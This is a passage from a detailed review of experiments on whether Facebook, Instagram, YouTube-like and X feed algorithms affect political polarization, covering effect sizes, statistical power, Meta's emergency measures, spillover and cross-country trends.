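| Usual algorithmic feed | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological feed | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

The rest came from sources without a clear political side. The first two rows concern the second step of the filter bubble claim, that algorithms narrow what people see. Facebook's ranking showed people more like-minded content than a chronological feed did, but also more cross-cutting content. The ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting content was about 2.6 to 1 in both feeds. So the ranking favoured content from partisan sources in general and hardly changed the balance between the sides. Like the earlier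 studies of Facebook's ranking, this comparison leaves out the effect of recommended friends, pages and groups.

Volunteers saw slightly more like-minded content than most users. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American adult who used Facebook at least monthly got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of these users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics.

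The chronological feed changed much besides the mix of political content. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that volunteers with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the usual-feed group. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% on Facebook, from 2.6% of the feed, and uncivil content fell by 43%. Removing reshares cut political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%.

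A fourth experiment paid people to stop using the platforms. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. They offered the rest $25 to deactivate for one week, so that both groups went through the same procedure but differed by five weeks of deactivation. During those five weeks, only 15 to 20% of the long deactivation group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% beforehand.

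### What happened to attitudes

Nyhan and colleagues measured eight kinds of attitude after the election, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims about the vote. Seven of the eight estimated effects of showing people fewer like-minded posts were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, on how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD towards more partisan answers, the opposite of what the filter bubble claim predicts. People who got fewer like-minded posts were also slightly more likely to click on, like or share the ones they did see.

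The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over issues or political knowledge. Removing reshares did not significantly affect polarization either, but it made people in the sample less informed about the news, by 0.07 standard deviations according to the economist Cunningham (2023). Guess explained that most of the political news people see on Facebook comes from reshares, and that trustworthy sources are more common in reshares than misleading ones. It is less certain that all Facebook users would lose knowledge in the same way.

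Deactivation had clearer effects, but mostly on outcomes other than polarization. Leaving Facebook reduced knowledge of recent news by 0.098 standard deviations. It also reduced political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. These effects help in interpreting the other results because they show that surveys of this kind can detect changes of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

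Allcott and colleagues estimate that leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.062 to almost exactly zero. On its own, this result would just pass the usual test of significance, but it fails after a preregistered correction for the chance that a study with many outcomes will produce some "significant" ones by luck. The estimate for Instagram was nearly the same, a reduction of 0.030 SD. Two such similar estimates, both in the direction critics would expect, make a small real effect plausible. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so an effect of this size would equal about a year and a half of growth.

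### How small an effect these studies could detect

How much these null results rule out depends largely on the number of participants. With *n* people in each of two equal groups, luck alone typically makes the groups' averages differ by about √(2/*n*) SD. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, and for that the effect must be about 2.8 times as large as the typical lucky difference. Rearranging gives the number of people needed:

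people per group = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations (SD). Detecting an effect of 0.12 SD takes about 1,100 people per group, and detecting one a quarter of that size, 0.03 SD, takes about sixteen times as many, or 17,400.

The same formula can also give the smallest effect that an experiment with groups of a given size could reliably detect. The deactivation groups were unequal, and comparing 4,900 people with 12,900 gives about the same statistical power as comparing two groups of 7,100. The table counts only people who answered a survey after the election, and its last two rows cover smaller parts of the like-minded experiment.

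| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer like-minded posts | about 11,700 and 11,700 | 0.037 SD |
| Facebook deactivation | about 4,900 and 12,900 | 0.047 SD |
| Instagram deactivation | about 3,700 and 9,800 | 0.054 SD |
| A fifth of the like-minded sample | about 2,300 and 2,300 | 0.08 SD |
| One per cent of the like-minded sample | about 117 and 117 | 0.37 SD |

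By this formula, even the like-minded experiment was too small to detect 0.03 SD reliably. But the researchers could detect smaller effects than the formula implies because they had asked people about their attitudes beforehand. Someone who strongly disliked the other party in September will usually still dislike it in November, so adjusting for earlier answers can remove much of the variation between people. For affective polarization, Nyhan and colleagues give the smallest detectable effect in their sample as 0.019 SD. Weighting the volunteers to resemble Facebook users in general makes the estimates less precise. Cunningham puts the 95% intervals for all three feed experiments at roughly 0.03 SD either side of zero.

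Between 1978 and 2020, the gap between Americans' feeling thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party grew from about 25 to 50 points, an increase that Cunningham reports as 1.08 SD. One standard deviation is therefore about 23 points, and 0.03 SD is less than one point. So for the average volunteer, changing the feed for up to three months almost certainly shifted affective polarization by less than two points. Nyhan and colleagues give a more cautious limit of 0.12 SD because it has to cover all eight of their outcomes, including the least precisely measured one.

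The smaller groups in the table matter because exposure is so concentrated. Nyhan and colleagues ran 272 subgroup tests, including by people's ideology and by how much like-minded content they already saw, and found no significant effects after correcting for multiple comparisons. These results are fairly reassuring about large subgroups, such as the most partisan fifth, but they provide very little evidence about the most extreme 1%, where the tests could easily have missed a shift of a third of a standard deviation.

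The experiments also changed people's lives less than the percentage changes in their feeds suggest. In the experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources, the average participant with the altered feed saw 92 such posts a day instead of 143. Political content made up about 13.5% of volunteers' feeds, so if like-minded posts were political at the same rate, participants saw about seven fewer political posts a day. They still had television, friends and the rest of the internet. The experiments also took place late in a bitter presidential campaign, when most people had made up their minds.

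Three months also could not undo whatever effects years of Facebook use had already had. The researchers did not think it ethical to push people further into like-minded feeds, so every treatment removed an influence, which may not reverse the effect of introducing it. The experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone around them kept their usual feeds, so the results leave out any effect that depends on a whole society using the same platform.

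Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media, including what experiments like these leave out, could be 10 or 20 times what they would measure. The experiments could have missed an effect of 0.03 SD, which would then correspond to a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD. He writes that the results are consistent with social media being responsible for all the growth in American polarization, but a total effect of that size would explain at most about half of the 1.1 SD rise over 40 years. It could explain all of the growth since Facebook began in 2004, if polarization rose at its average rate during that time. Cunningham himself doubts, on other evidence, that social media caused most of the rise.

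Meta's president of global affairs drew a broader conclusion, writing in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the findings add to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization" (Clegg, 2023). The word "alone" makes this claim hard to refute, since hardly anyone thinks Facebook is the only cause. The experiments support the narrower claim that removing any one of these features for a few months, from adults who had mostly used Facebook for years, did not noticeably reduce their hostility towards the other party. This weakens the case for a chronological feed, which was commonly proposed at the time as a way to calm politics down.

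### The emergency changes

Around the election, Meta also changed the algorithmic feed that served as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed did not report these measures. It found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which readers could take to mean that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

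Bagchi and colleagues checked this with a separate Meta dataset that counted views of news links across the platform. From election day, 3 November, until early March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year around the experiment. They argue that the emergency measures may explain much of the difference between the two feeds. They acknowledge that their definition of "untrustworthy" differs from that of Guess and colleagues, and that the periods overlap only partly.

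Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat insufficient because the usual feed itself changed partway through the study. Their objection is reasonable, because a reader who doesn't know about the emergency measures can't tell how unusual that feed was, although random assignment still makes it fair to compare the two feeds as they were that autumn. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no obligation to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could use this freedom to improve its feed while researchers are studying it. They do not show that Meta had this motive, and false claims about the election gave it an obvious reason to change the feed regardless.

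A rough calculation suggests that, without the emergency measures, the chronological feed would still have contained more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic feed, but by a smaller margin. If the measures caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 1.3 times as much untrustworthy content without them. The chronological feed would then have contained about 28% more than the algorithmic feed, instead of 69% more. The drop covers only the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, so the true correction may be smaller, although the two sets of figures measure slightly different things.

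This objection applies less to the attitude results. In the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, Facebook's algorithm still ranked both groups' feeds, so the emergency measures presumably reached everyone. The objection applies more to the test of the chronological feed, because if Facebook's ordinary ranking polarizes people and the emergency version did not, comparing a chronological feed with the emergency version could hide the harm. But the first survey after the election began on 4 November, when participants had spent almost six weeks with their assigned feeds and only about a day in the period of the drop.

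The deactivation experiment provides a further check because its participants were off Facebook until election day, so the comparison group was using the platform almost entirely before the share of untrustworthy content fell. The effect on affective polarization was still only about 0.03 SD. However, Meta has not published the dates of most of the 63 changes, and it had already reduced partisan content on Facebook before the experiments began. An experiment on Facebook as it was in 2016, which nobody can run now, might have found something different.

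## Experiments that did not need the platform's permission

Researchers can change what people see on social media without the company's help. They can pay users to follow different accounts or choose a different setting, ask them to install software that rearranges the feed, or build an imitation of the site. These experiments are usually smaller than the ones Meta ran, but no company can veto them, and they can add an influence as well as remove one.

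Three early experiments had mixed results. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American partisans to follow a Twitter bot that reposted messages from the other side. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review article, Republicans became more polarized, while the increase among Democrats was not statistically significant. Ro'ee Levy (2021) asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, and their affective polarization fell slightly. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections, which reduced political polarization.

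If isolation from opposing views were the main problem, Bail's participants should have become less polarized too. The results may differ because news outlets and partisan tweets present the other side's views in very different tones. Bail and Levy varied both which side a post came from and how hostile it was at the same time, and later experiments have separated the two.

### An imitation of YouTube

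Liu and colleagues tested the third step of the filter bubble claim by making recommendations more one-sided and then measuring opinions. On their imitation of YouTube, each person started with a real video about gun control or the minimum wage, chose the next one from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Everyone answered opinion questions roughly a week before the session and again right after it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

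The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But opinions hardly moved. The recommendations had only two significant effects on policy views, both in one of the minimum wage studies. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved right by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved right by 0.05. An effect of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. The studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably did not miss a large one.

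However, participants chose only four videos after the first, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is about a quarter to half of one video per person. The experiment is good evidence that slanting the recommendations does little to change opinions in one sitting, but weaker evidence about the effects of one-sided viewing, because most people's viewing did not become much more one-sided.

The first video had a clearer effect. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video went on to watch far fewer liberal videos than those who started with a liberal one, and they ended up slightly more conservative. With balanced recommendations, neither difference was detectable. So videos could shift opinions a little, at least when the recommendations that followed leaned the same way.

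Liu and colleagues also tested for a rabbit-hole effect. They showed 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, with no choice of what to watch next. Some sequences became steadily more extreme, but these changed opinions no more than sequences that stayed at the same level of extremity throughout.

A newer experiment was less reassuring. Jason Burton and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans for their beliefs on six topics, showed them feeds of three short posts, and asked again. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that they compared five ways of choosing the posts. Posts popular with the reader's own political side led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, and readers rated those feeds as more insightful. Burton's participants could not choose their posts, and they answered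 right after reading arguments on the same topic. These conditions make an effect easier to find than on Liu's site, but less likely to resemble what happens when people scroll through a feed at home.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test years of exposure or detect effects on a small, susceptible group. They defend the short session by noting that comparable experiments often find effects, even though the typical exposure in those experiments was 101 seconds. Their total of 8,883 participants counts everyone they recruited, and they analysed 6,044 people in the three main studies after exclusions. The recommendations came from YouTube but did not adapt to each person's history. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists an unrestricted grant from Meta among its funding sources.

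### Hostile posts on X

An imitation site lacks the friends, habits and current news that people find on a real one. Browser extensions solve this problem by letting researchers change the feed on the real site. An extension can reorder posts after X sends them to the user's computer and before the browser displays them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which an extension sent each batch of posts to the researchers' server. A language model scored the posts, and the server returned them in a new order. The feed took about three seconds longer to load when a user first opened it, including in the control groups.

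The researchers counted a political post as hostile if the model detected at least four of eight features in it, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds met this definition. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group, and both ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of the ordinary feed followed by seven of the altered one.

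People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on the 100-point thermometer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals almost reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but together they are more convincing. If hostile posts had no effect, each experiment would have about a 1 in 40 chance of a significant result in the expected direction, and the chance of both would be about 1 in 1,600.

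These figures measure only warmth towards the other party, not the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. Piccardi and colleagues asked for the final ratings one day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards. Short surveys inside the feed showed that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder, but those differences had disappeared by the end of the experiment. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no change to their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

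The extension moved hostile posts down regardless of which side they came from, and people still felt warmer toward the other party. This suggests that hostility matters independently of one-sidedness, and it may help explain why Bail and Levy got opposite results. Meta's experiment on like-minded sources changed the balance between the sides without targeting hostile posts, and found no such effect.

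Ordinary feeds may do the same damage, depending on how much hostility their ranking adds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The tweets that the ranking selected expressed 0.24 SD more animosity towards the other side and left readers feeling 0.17 SD worse about that side. However, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts attracted more than non-political ones. Ranking might therefore increase hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

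The results may not hold for people who see little politics in their feeds. People could take part only if at least 5% of their feed concerned politics or social issues, which excluded about a quarter of those screened.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. They analysed data from 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to the ordinary feeds or to one of the alternatives. They picked three of the alternatives through a competition among researchers and chose the other two themselves. Google's Jigsaw unit, which makes the text classifier used in those two, helped fund the study.

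| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | 0.042 SD lower |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Lower, not significant |
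| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | 0.044 SD lower |

The experiment had only about 1,400 people per ranking, too few to show which ranking worked best. Across all five rankings, affective polarization averaged 0.027 standard deviations lower than with the ordinary feeds. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points because they felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

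Stray and colleagues equate those 1.5 points with about two and a half years of growth in American polarization. The effect on their full index, which also covers how comfortable people would be with friends from the other party, was 0.027 SD. That equals only about 15 months of growth at 0.021 SD a year, the rate Allcott and colleagues used for their 2020 experiment.

The estimate is also slightly smaller than the 0.031 SD effect of leaving Facebook in 2020, which was not significant after correction for multiple outcomes. Although the two estimates are almost the same, readers could easily take one experiment as proof that feeds matter and the other as proof that they don't. Three of the ten main outcomes that Stray and colleagues registered changed significantly at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.5 significant results in ten, so the rankings probably had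 some effect, though the polarization result on its own is not especially secure.

The other two significant effects were on time spent on the platforms and the quality of people's experience. People with the new rankings spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Even Add News, which its designers meant to inform people, did not detectably improve their knowledge.

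The effect might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones. But many participants dropped out, with 16,823 responses to the first survey and 3,739 to the last, although Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed.

This experiment shows that a redesigned feed can reduce hostility a little, which is useful when choosing a remedy, but not that ordinary feeds caused the hostility. Reading more news from varied outlets might calm people down even if their hostility came from television or their families.

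Most independent teams cannot detect effects this small. William Brady and colleagues planned to give 1,600 people one of three custom feeds on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders write their own ranking systems. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Nature's file of referees' reports, one referee objected that the plan could detect only effects of 0.10 SD or more. Levy's experiment, one of the larger ones in this literature, had 17,635 participants, and the referee put its effect at 0.03 to 0.06 SD.

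### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed, called "For you", and a chronological one, called "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment in the summer of 2023. They paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Beforehand, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. Some people therefore had to switch the algorithm on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

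Meta's 2020 experiment had tested only the effect of turning the algorithmic feed off. On X, turning it off also had no significant effect on political views, but people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative by 0.12 SD (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

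The raw answers show the pattern more clearly. In the table, the first column of figures gives the average share of people's top policy priorities that Republicans tend to stress, such as immigration and crime. The second gives the share of people who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and the third gives the share who did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

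| Feed before and during the study | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, stayed | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, switched to algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, stayed | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, switched to chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed differed from the other three groups, which were similar to one another. After seven weeks with the algorithm, former chronological users gave roughly the same answers as people who had used it all along.

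Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between switching on and switching off. Among people who switched off, the estimated change was 0.02 SD towards conservative views. The published P value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about 0.03 SD towards liberal views to 0.06 SD towards conservative ones. A return of 0.12 SD towards liberal views is well outside that interval.

### Does the algorithm's effect persist?

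Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm introduces people to accounts that they then follow. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them. If they are right, Meta's comparison of feeds came too late, because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed.

There is some direct evidence for this. Among people who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The chronological feeds of those who switched also contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

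Each of the two groups had fewer than 300 people, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points is only about ten people. The gap in views of Zelensky was 7.4 points, so newly followed accounts may explain only part of the change in opinions. Some people presumably changed their minds because of what the algorithm was showing them at the time, and nobody knows whether they would have changed back if it had been switched off. To find out, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for chronological users and later switch it off for the same people.

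The experiment measured the effect of switching the algorithmic feed on among 1,206 users who had chosen the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among 3,759 users who had kept the default. Random assignment makes comparisons fair within each group but not between the two. The chronological users were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Perhaps people who pay close attention to their feed respond to what it contains, while people who keep the default respond less to any change, which would produce the same pattern without any lasting effect.

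Gauthier and colleagues checked this as far as their data allowed. They reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the results hardly changed. They acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain the difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, called the persistence hypothesis probably the study's most significant contribution, but also warned about unobserved differences. Also commenting there, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán noted that the study could not show how the algorithm affects someone new to X. Newcomers would be a good test because they have no earlier exposure that could affect the result.

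The persistence account also does not easily explain why switching on the algorithmic feed affected chronological users. Because that feed was the default, many of them had presumably used it before they opted out. If its effects last, they should already have followed the accounts it recommended, and switching it back on should have changed little. They may have left it years earlier, or X may have changed the ranking since, but the study cannot show which explanation is right.

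The result also depends on analysing the two groups separately. Weighting the two effects by group size gives an average difference between the feeds of about 0.02 SD, which is not significant. In the experiment's public registration, *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, Hodler (2023) describes a simple comparison between people assigned to each feed and does not mention a split by starting feed. Part of the registration is not public, so the split may have been planned. The split also makes sense, because switching an algorithm on and switching it off are different treatments. But a result like this deserves less trust than one from a comparison the researchers had publicly committed to, at least until someone repeats it.

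Persistent follows cannot explain all of Meta's results either. The experiment on like-minded sources demoted posts even from pages people had followed for years, and attitudes still did not change. Leaving Facebook removed all such posts, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that it lowered reported votes for Trump in 2020, as their account would predict, although the effect missed the preregistered threshold for significance.

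The finding that switching on X's algorithm moved some people to the right in 2023 is fairly solid. It is plausible that the shift would outlast the algorithm, but the evidence for this is much thinner. Still, the possibility is enough to undermine a common inference from the Meta experiments, that if removing an algorithm changes nothing, the algorithm never had an effect.

### A shift to the right is not a filter bubble

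X's algorithm moved opinion in one direction, whereas filter bubbles should push liberals and conservatives further apart. It also raised the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw, from 5.4% in their chronological feeds to 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. For Republicans and Independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%.

Democrats' feeds were still extremely one-sided, most of all in the chronological version, although the algorithm may have earlier suggested some of the accounts people followed. Posts by political activists came closer to Pariser's prediction, since the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side. It also cut news organisations' share of posts in the feed from 27% to 11%.

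The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly. So the people who moved were already open to the conservative messages that the algorithm was showing them more often. A measure of affective polarization could easily miss this, because people can adopt their party's position on Ukraine without liking the other party any less. The Meta studies concentrated on polarization, so their null results are weaker evidence against a shift in one direction than against growing hostility.

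The distinction affects which remedy makes sense. Showing people more opposing views is a reasonable response to a filter bubble, but X's algorithm was already doing that for Democrats. People would need to compare the platform's output as a whole with some neutral standard to notice an overall political lean.

The conservative lean may not be deliberate. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the ranking promotes whatever attracts engagement, which in this case happened to be conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company. On another platform, or in another country, the same kind of ranking could favour the left.

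## Effects on whole societies that individual experiments can miss

Suppose a new ranking system makes everyone in a country slightly angrier about politics. People then make their friends angrier, politicians find that insults win votes, and television covers the insults. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered volunteers measures only the feed's direct effect on each volunteer. Friends, politicians and television reach volunteers in both groups, so their influence cancels out in the comparison. But the fourth step of the filter bubble claim, harm to society, concerns the direct and indirect effects combined.

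Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025, since revised) that people have read too much into the small effects found in such experiments. They give four reasons: an outcome for a whole society may not be the sum of effects on individuals, effects may not reverse when their cause is removed, users and algorithms keep changing each other, and one person's treatment affects other people. They expect these problems to usually push estimates towards zero.

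### Votes that spread between friends

Their best example is a voting experiment. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a message encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 613,000 randomly chosen users saw no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records and found that the message raised turnout among those who saw it by 0.39 percentage points, or about 60,000 votes.

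People in both groups had friends who saw the message, so simply comparing the groups' turnout would miss any effect those friends passed on. To measure this indirect effect, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who saw the message with the friends of people who did not. It added about 280,000 votes, more than four times the direct effect. All of it came through close friendships, which made up only 7% of friendships on the site.

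When Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, the direct effect was 0.24 points, though they could distinguish it from zero only after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. Each close friend who saw the message at the top of the page raised a person's own turnout by about 0.10 points, and people had about five close friends on average:

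indirect votes per direct vote = 5 × 0.10 / 0.24 ≈ 2

Facebook's 2012 election message produced about 90,000 votes directly and another 180,000 indirectly, so its total effect was three times its direct effect. In 2010 the total was nearly six times the direct effect. If hostility between parties spread in the same way, an individual effect of 0.03 SD, roughly the largest that Meta's 2020 experiments could have missed, would become 0.09 to 0.17 SD. That would matter, but it is a small part of the 1.1 SD rise in American affective polarization since 1978. Nobody knows whether hostility spreads like this. Facebook's message asked people to tell their friends that they had voted, which probably made its effect spread unusually far.

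The voting studies also weaken one part of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' case. Both studies randomised individuals and still measured spillover, because the researchers knew who was friends with whom and could look up the friends' voting records. Spillover would have been much harder to measure in Meta's 2020 experiments. The participants were scattered among more than 200 million American users, so few would have had a close friend in the study, and no public record lists people's feelings about the other party.

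Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe polarization as a collective outcome that can't be inferred from individuals. This is true of, say, the decline of democratic institutions, but less true of affective polarization, because the national figure is an average of individuals' thermometer ratings. If changing everyone's feed has a larger effect per person than changing one person's feed, people must be influencing one another, directly or through politicians and the media.

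### Effects that last, build up or leak

Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine researchers who test whether the language app Duolingo works by asking long-standing users to stop practising for a week. The users still speak the language, so the researchers conclude that the app taught them nothing. They wrongly assume that removing a cause removes its effect. An effect that persists after its cause is removed shows hysteresis.

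Years of Facebook use before the 2020 experiments may have had similarly lasting effects on people's attitudes and on which accounts they followed. A whole society might also show hysteresis if a platform started a conflict that then kept itself going. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the X experiment as a clear case of hysteresis, because switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not, although differences between the two groups of users could also explain that result.

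A feedback loop exists when two things keep changing each other. YouTube's recommender learns from what a person watches, and its recommendations may change the person's tastes, which the recommender then learns. A short experiment captures only one turn of the loop and could even get the direction of the long-term effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a two-week trial of giving up smoking would find that quitting makes people irritable and leads them to gain weight.

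Spillover, an effect of one person's treatment on people who were not treated, can distort an experiment's results as well as go unmeasured. A volunteer with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and reshared. These posts make the chronological and algorithmic groups more alike, which shrinks the measured difference. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that the browser extension that reordered hostile posts on X had larger effects than Meta's experiments partly because it acted on the posts themselves, however they reached the feed.

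Hysteresis and this kind of contamination give good reason to expect that experiments underestimate effects. The direction of the error is less certain for feedback and social influence, because people also react against one another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can overestimate effects, and give the example of crowd-written fact-checks. Attaching these to misleading posts reduced sharing considerably in trials, but on the real platform they often arrived after influential accounts had already spread the post.

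### Who became more polarized, and where

Population surveys avoid most of these problems because they record what happened after all the influences had acted. But they can't easily separate those influences from other things that happened at the same time.

In *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) reasoned that if social media were the main cause, polarization should have grown fastest among the people who used it most. They combined nine measures of polarization from American election surveys into one index. Between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.05 among adults under 40 and by 0.38 among those aged 75 and over. About 80% of the younger group used social media in 2012, compared with less than 20% of the older group. Brown University (2017) reported that the pattern held when the researchers extended the comparison to 2016.

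This comparison assumes that the young did not polarize the old, as Boxell and colleagues acknowledged. Young people might have influenced their grandparents, or pushed politicians and television channels towards more extreme positions that older people then followed. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Boxell and colleagues added that such spillovers would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect. Going by their figures, if social media caused all the change in both age groups, its effect on people who mostly didn't use it was more than seven times its effect on people who mostly did. The ratio could be lower only if something else was reducing polarization among the young or increasing it among the old.

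The result is stronger evidence against social media as a cause of polarization than against the internet in general. Until 2008, internet access grew about as much among the old as among the young, and after that it grew faster among the old. The age pattern is therefore consistent with the view that polarization follows growth in access rather than its level.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret than the headline result suggests. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, assembled 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Affective polarization rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six. It did not rise faster where internet use grew faster. In a 2020 version of the paper covering nine countries, they called the pattern less consistent with universal causes such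 as the internet, but the published abstract does not include that sentence.

The four-decade trends mix years with social media and years without it. Boxell and colleagues also estimated separate trends for the periods before and after 2000, shown here as points on the 100-point scale per decade:

| Country | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Japan | −2.3 | +6.6 |
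| France | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Canada | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| Denmark | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| New Zealand | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Sweden | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Australia | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Norway | −3.0 | +0.4 |
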